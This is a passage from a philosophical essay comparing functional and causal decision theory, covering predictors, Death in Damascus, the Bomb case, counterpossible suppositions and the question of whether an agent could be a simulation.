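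In a reply to MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, another defender of this family of theories, suggests that FDT agents needn't want to take one box against every predictor. Leaving $1,000 behind doesn't make an English agent Scottish, so it can't affect a prediction based on nationality. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) adds that Scots who understand this predictor should take both boxes too, and collect $1,001,000. This is convincing about nationality, but it means that FDT's defenders can't support one-boxing just by pointing out how often the predictor is right. They also need to know how she makes her predictions, which the usual story doesn't describe.

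Demski also suggests that even prediction by nationality might depend slightly on the agent's procedure. Suppose 10% of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children. When one of them imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the others choosing differently too, which would change the statistics the predictor uses.

The same suggestion applies to the gene example, because Death must have learned that carriers flee. If the man's procedure had output "stay", the tenth of carriers who act on their reasoning would have stayed, and 80% of carriers would have fled instead of 90%. Death would still have waited for them in Aleppo. But if only 55% of carriers fled, the same change would reduce that to 45%, and Death would wait for them in Damascus. FDT's advice can therefore depend on how many other people reason as the man does, even if Death learns nothing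 about his reasoning.

### Whether a small difference should change the answer

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that makes people take one box and also determines whether the opaque box contains money. An FDT agent ignores the condition and takes both boxes. If another agent instead checks for the condition and fills the box for people who have it, MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing, but he can't see why adding this agent should matter. He argues that if the condition itself gradually became more complicated and more like a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

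The go-between needn't change what the agent should do. A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that in both versions the condition causes the agent's decision and doesn't depend on it, so she should take both boxes. The eye-colour predictor is also an agent, and FDT recommends two-boxing against her. This answers the first half of MacAskill's objection but not the gradual sequence.

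Demski answers that any theory that recommends the best option will sometimes change its advice because of a tiny difference. A one-cent change in price can change which of two hotels you should book, and a slight change in the probability of a causal link can change what CDT recommends. In the Damascus table, FDT's advice switches when the chance reaches 0.995, but both acts are worth about 2 near that point, so the switch hardly matters.

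This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose instead that a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, and that the agent knows every physical detail. Then one minute change somewhere in MacAskill's sequence would take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better, if the resulting predictor was right 99% of the time. That jump is much harder to accept than a change of hotel.

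To avoid it, FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are and how closely their outputs should vary together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that a predictor's output should still vary with the agent's if the predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent's algorithm. The paper concedes that nobody has a full theory of this kind of similarity.

MacAskill doubts that there are facts for such a theory to describe. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. If it means the opposite, the two calculators run the same algorithm and write the answers differently. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines settles which description is correct. With enough freedom to interpret physical states, we might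 even find FDT's algorithm in some part of the US economy, and an agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a version of FDT that doesn't need such facts. The agent looks for a way to match her decision process to something in the world, such as a rule for converting one calculator's display into the other's. She uses a match only if she can check it and benefit from acting on it. Nobody has found such a match with the US economy. A gene also fails, because to confirm the match we would have to see the gene change when the decision changed. The pragmatic agent therefore takes one box if the predictor simulates her and both boxes if the predictor reads a gene.

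This approach is sensible, though it makes the right choice depend on what each agent can discover, as the post accepts. It also removes FDT's advantage in Damascus. A pragmatic agent who finds no useful match falls back on CDT, so she would be as unstable as a CDT agent against a Death who reads genes.

### Supposing that a fixed function gives another output

Even if Death plainly runs a copy of the man's procedure, FDT requires the man to suppose that a fixed function gives an output it logically can't give. Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square. MacAskill similarly complains that when he tries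 to imagine the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines laws of nature so different that there are no atoms, let alone boxes of money.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would remain coherent. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. She would then reject something implied by axioms she is certain of, which the laws of probability forbid. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed. If FDT's output in Damascus were different, its output in Newcomb's problem might be different too, and the man might end up choosing a city because of what that would mean for the choice of boxes in Newcomb's problem.

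Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, since such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason in a passage that *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes. They say an agent can't just imagine running a different function, but has to imagine everyone who predicts her actual function behaving as if it gave the other output.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defends a supposition like Schwarz's, although he favours CDT. The words "my decision algorithm" can refer to the function the man actually runs (the *de re* reading) or to whatever function he runs in the situation he is imagining (the *de dicto* reading). The function he actually runs couldn't have given another output, but he could have run a different one, just as a manufacturer could have built a calculator to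 multiply instead of add. On the *de dicto* reading, FDT's supposition is therefore an ordinary one. Kocurek thinks it still gives the answers FDT's defenders want. If the man's algorithm had been one that outputs "flee", Death's book would have listed Aleppo. This reading also suits real people, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

It works if Death examined the man, since Death would have examined whatever algorithm the man had. It works less well for two people who reason alike in separate rooms. One of them can imagine having a different algorithm without imagining any change in the other, so she needs another reason to cooperate. The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares has some force in this case.

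The *de dicto* reading also causes a problem in the gene example. Levinstein and Soares kept FDT from giving the same answer as CDT in Murder Lesion by insisting that a lesion can't change the output of a fixed function. But a gene could influence *which* algorithm a man runs, as Neal's lesion influenced which decision rule people used. If it does, then as he grows more confident that his algorithm outputs "flee", he also grows more confident that he has the gene, and staying starts to look better. His genes would be the same if he had a different algorithm, so he ends up with CDT's calculation and its instability.

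An agent can't avoid the impossible supposition if she is certain which function she runs and would remain certain whatever she supposed about its output. Kocurek thinks few people are like this, though someone might become this certain after years of therapy, a series of brain scans or complete conversion to a decision theory. Artificial agents that can read their own source code are likelier examples, and he notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

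Kocurek argues that philosophers already have several accounts for these agents. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to ours. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek has helped to develop a third approach, which treats an impossible supposition as a change in how the agent interprets her own words. This approach also answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. When an agent supposes a contradiction, the theorist describing her can distinguish her use of "not" from his own. What she calls "A and not-A" can then have probability 1, while what he calls "A and not-A" has probability 0, as the laws of probability require.

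Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, because the reinterpretations that count as reasonable vary with the context. The man in Damascus needs to know whether changing his procedure's output should also change the entry in Death's book or the result of a gene test. Kocurek's method can represent either answer but doesn't determine which is right.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill thinks FDT goes wrong even when the predictor certainly simulated the agent. In his example, *Bomb*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she expected the agent to take Right. FDT recommends taking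 Left because if the agent's procedure output "Left", the simulation's would too, and there would be no bomb.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill says FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which anyone who knows exactly what each option will bring must take the best one.

Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the odds that held before the prediction. People who would take Left nearly always find no bomb there and save $100. On those odds, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares objecting to the bomb with complaining about an excellent bet because you happened to lose it. Other commenters point out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver who has already rescued you from the desert.

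These replies give a good reason to want to be someone who would take Left, but much less reason to take it while looking at the bomb. The same difference divided the two sides over the termite letter. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* doubts that the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the policy or the act.

Another commenter asks what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note, the agent in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation.

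### Whether the man could be Death's simulation

Neal uses the same uncertainty to defend CDT. He thinks taking both boxes is right when the predictor is moderately accurate and relies on broad categories, such as a person's education. But he argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that anything that works as a mind does is conscious, the simulation would have experiences just like the participant's. Someone making the choice therefore wouldn't know whether she was the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the prediction, so Neal concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing.

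Suppose she thinks each possibility is equally likely and, in either case, wants the participant to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the participant to receive an extra $1,000,000. If she is the participant, it costs her $1,000. So one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average, and it remains better as long as her credence that she is the simulation is above about 0.1%.

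A predictor might not need a conscious simulation, because people may have habits that make some of their choices easy to forecast. One could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, but that is a substantial claim about minds. The argument also works only if the simulation cares what happens to the participant. A commenter on MacAskill's essay describes a selfish chooser who reasons that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. She therefore considers only the possibility that she is real, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes.

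Even if we grant Neal's premises, his argument doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus. Suppose Death simulated the man, who thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation or the real man and wants the real man to do well. If he is the simulation, his choice determines which city Death goes to. If he is real, Death is already in the city the simulation chose. In both cases, a CDT agent holds the other copy's choice fixed.

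| | The other copy stays | The other copy flees |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 999.5 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999.5 | −1 |

If the other copy stays, for example, fleeing is worth 1,000 if he is the simulation, because it sends Death to Aleppo while the real man stays safely in Damascus. It is worth 999 if he is real, because he escapes at a cost of 1, so the average is 999.5.

Each copy therefore wants to choose the city that the other doesn't. But the man knows that they choose alike, so his choice is still unstable. The equilibrium credence in staying falls only slightly, from 0.5005 to 0.50025. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the simulation should take one box whatever the participant does. Neal finds that CDT can be unstable when he applies simulation to "Newcomb insurance", a variant with more than one decision. He thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability still lead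 to a sensible choice.

The man could escape the instability by supposing that both copies would change their choice together, but he would then be reasoning by FDT, not CDT. He could also escape Death if he could tell which copy he was. He would flee in the simulation and stay in reality, surviving without paying the fare. But that would make Death's forecast wrong, so if Death never makes mistakes, the man must have no way to tell which copy he is.

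A CDT agent also still refuses to buy the merchant's coin. Suppose Death picks a city at random whenever he foresees that the man will buy it. Whatever the man believes about the other copy, going to one of the cities still looks at least as likely to save his life as buying the coin, and it doesn't risk wasting a dollar.

On Olympus, climbing is no longer causally dominated if the man might be the simulation, because a simulated climb sends Death up the mountain. When he is certain that both copies will climb, climbing is 501 better than going to a city if he is the simulation and 500 worse if he is real. Climbing is better by just 0.5 on average, so CDT endorses it, but only for someone already confident that he will climb.

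A Death who reads genes doesn't simulate anyone, so the man has no reason to think he might be a simulation, and CDT is as unstable as before.
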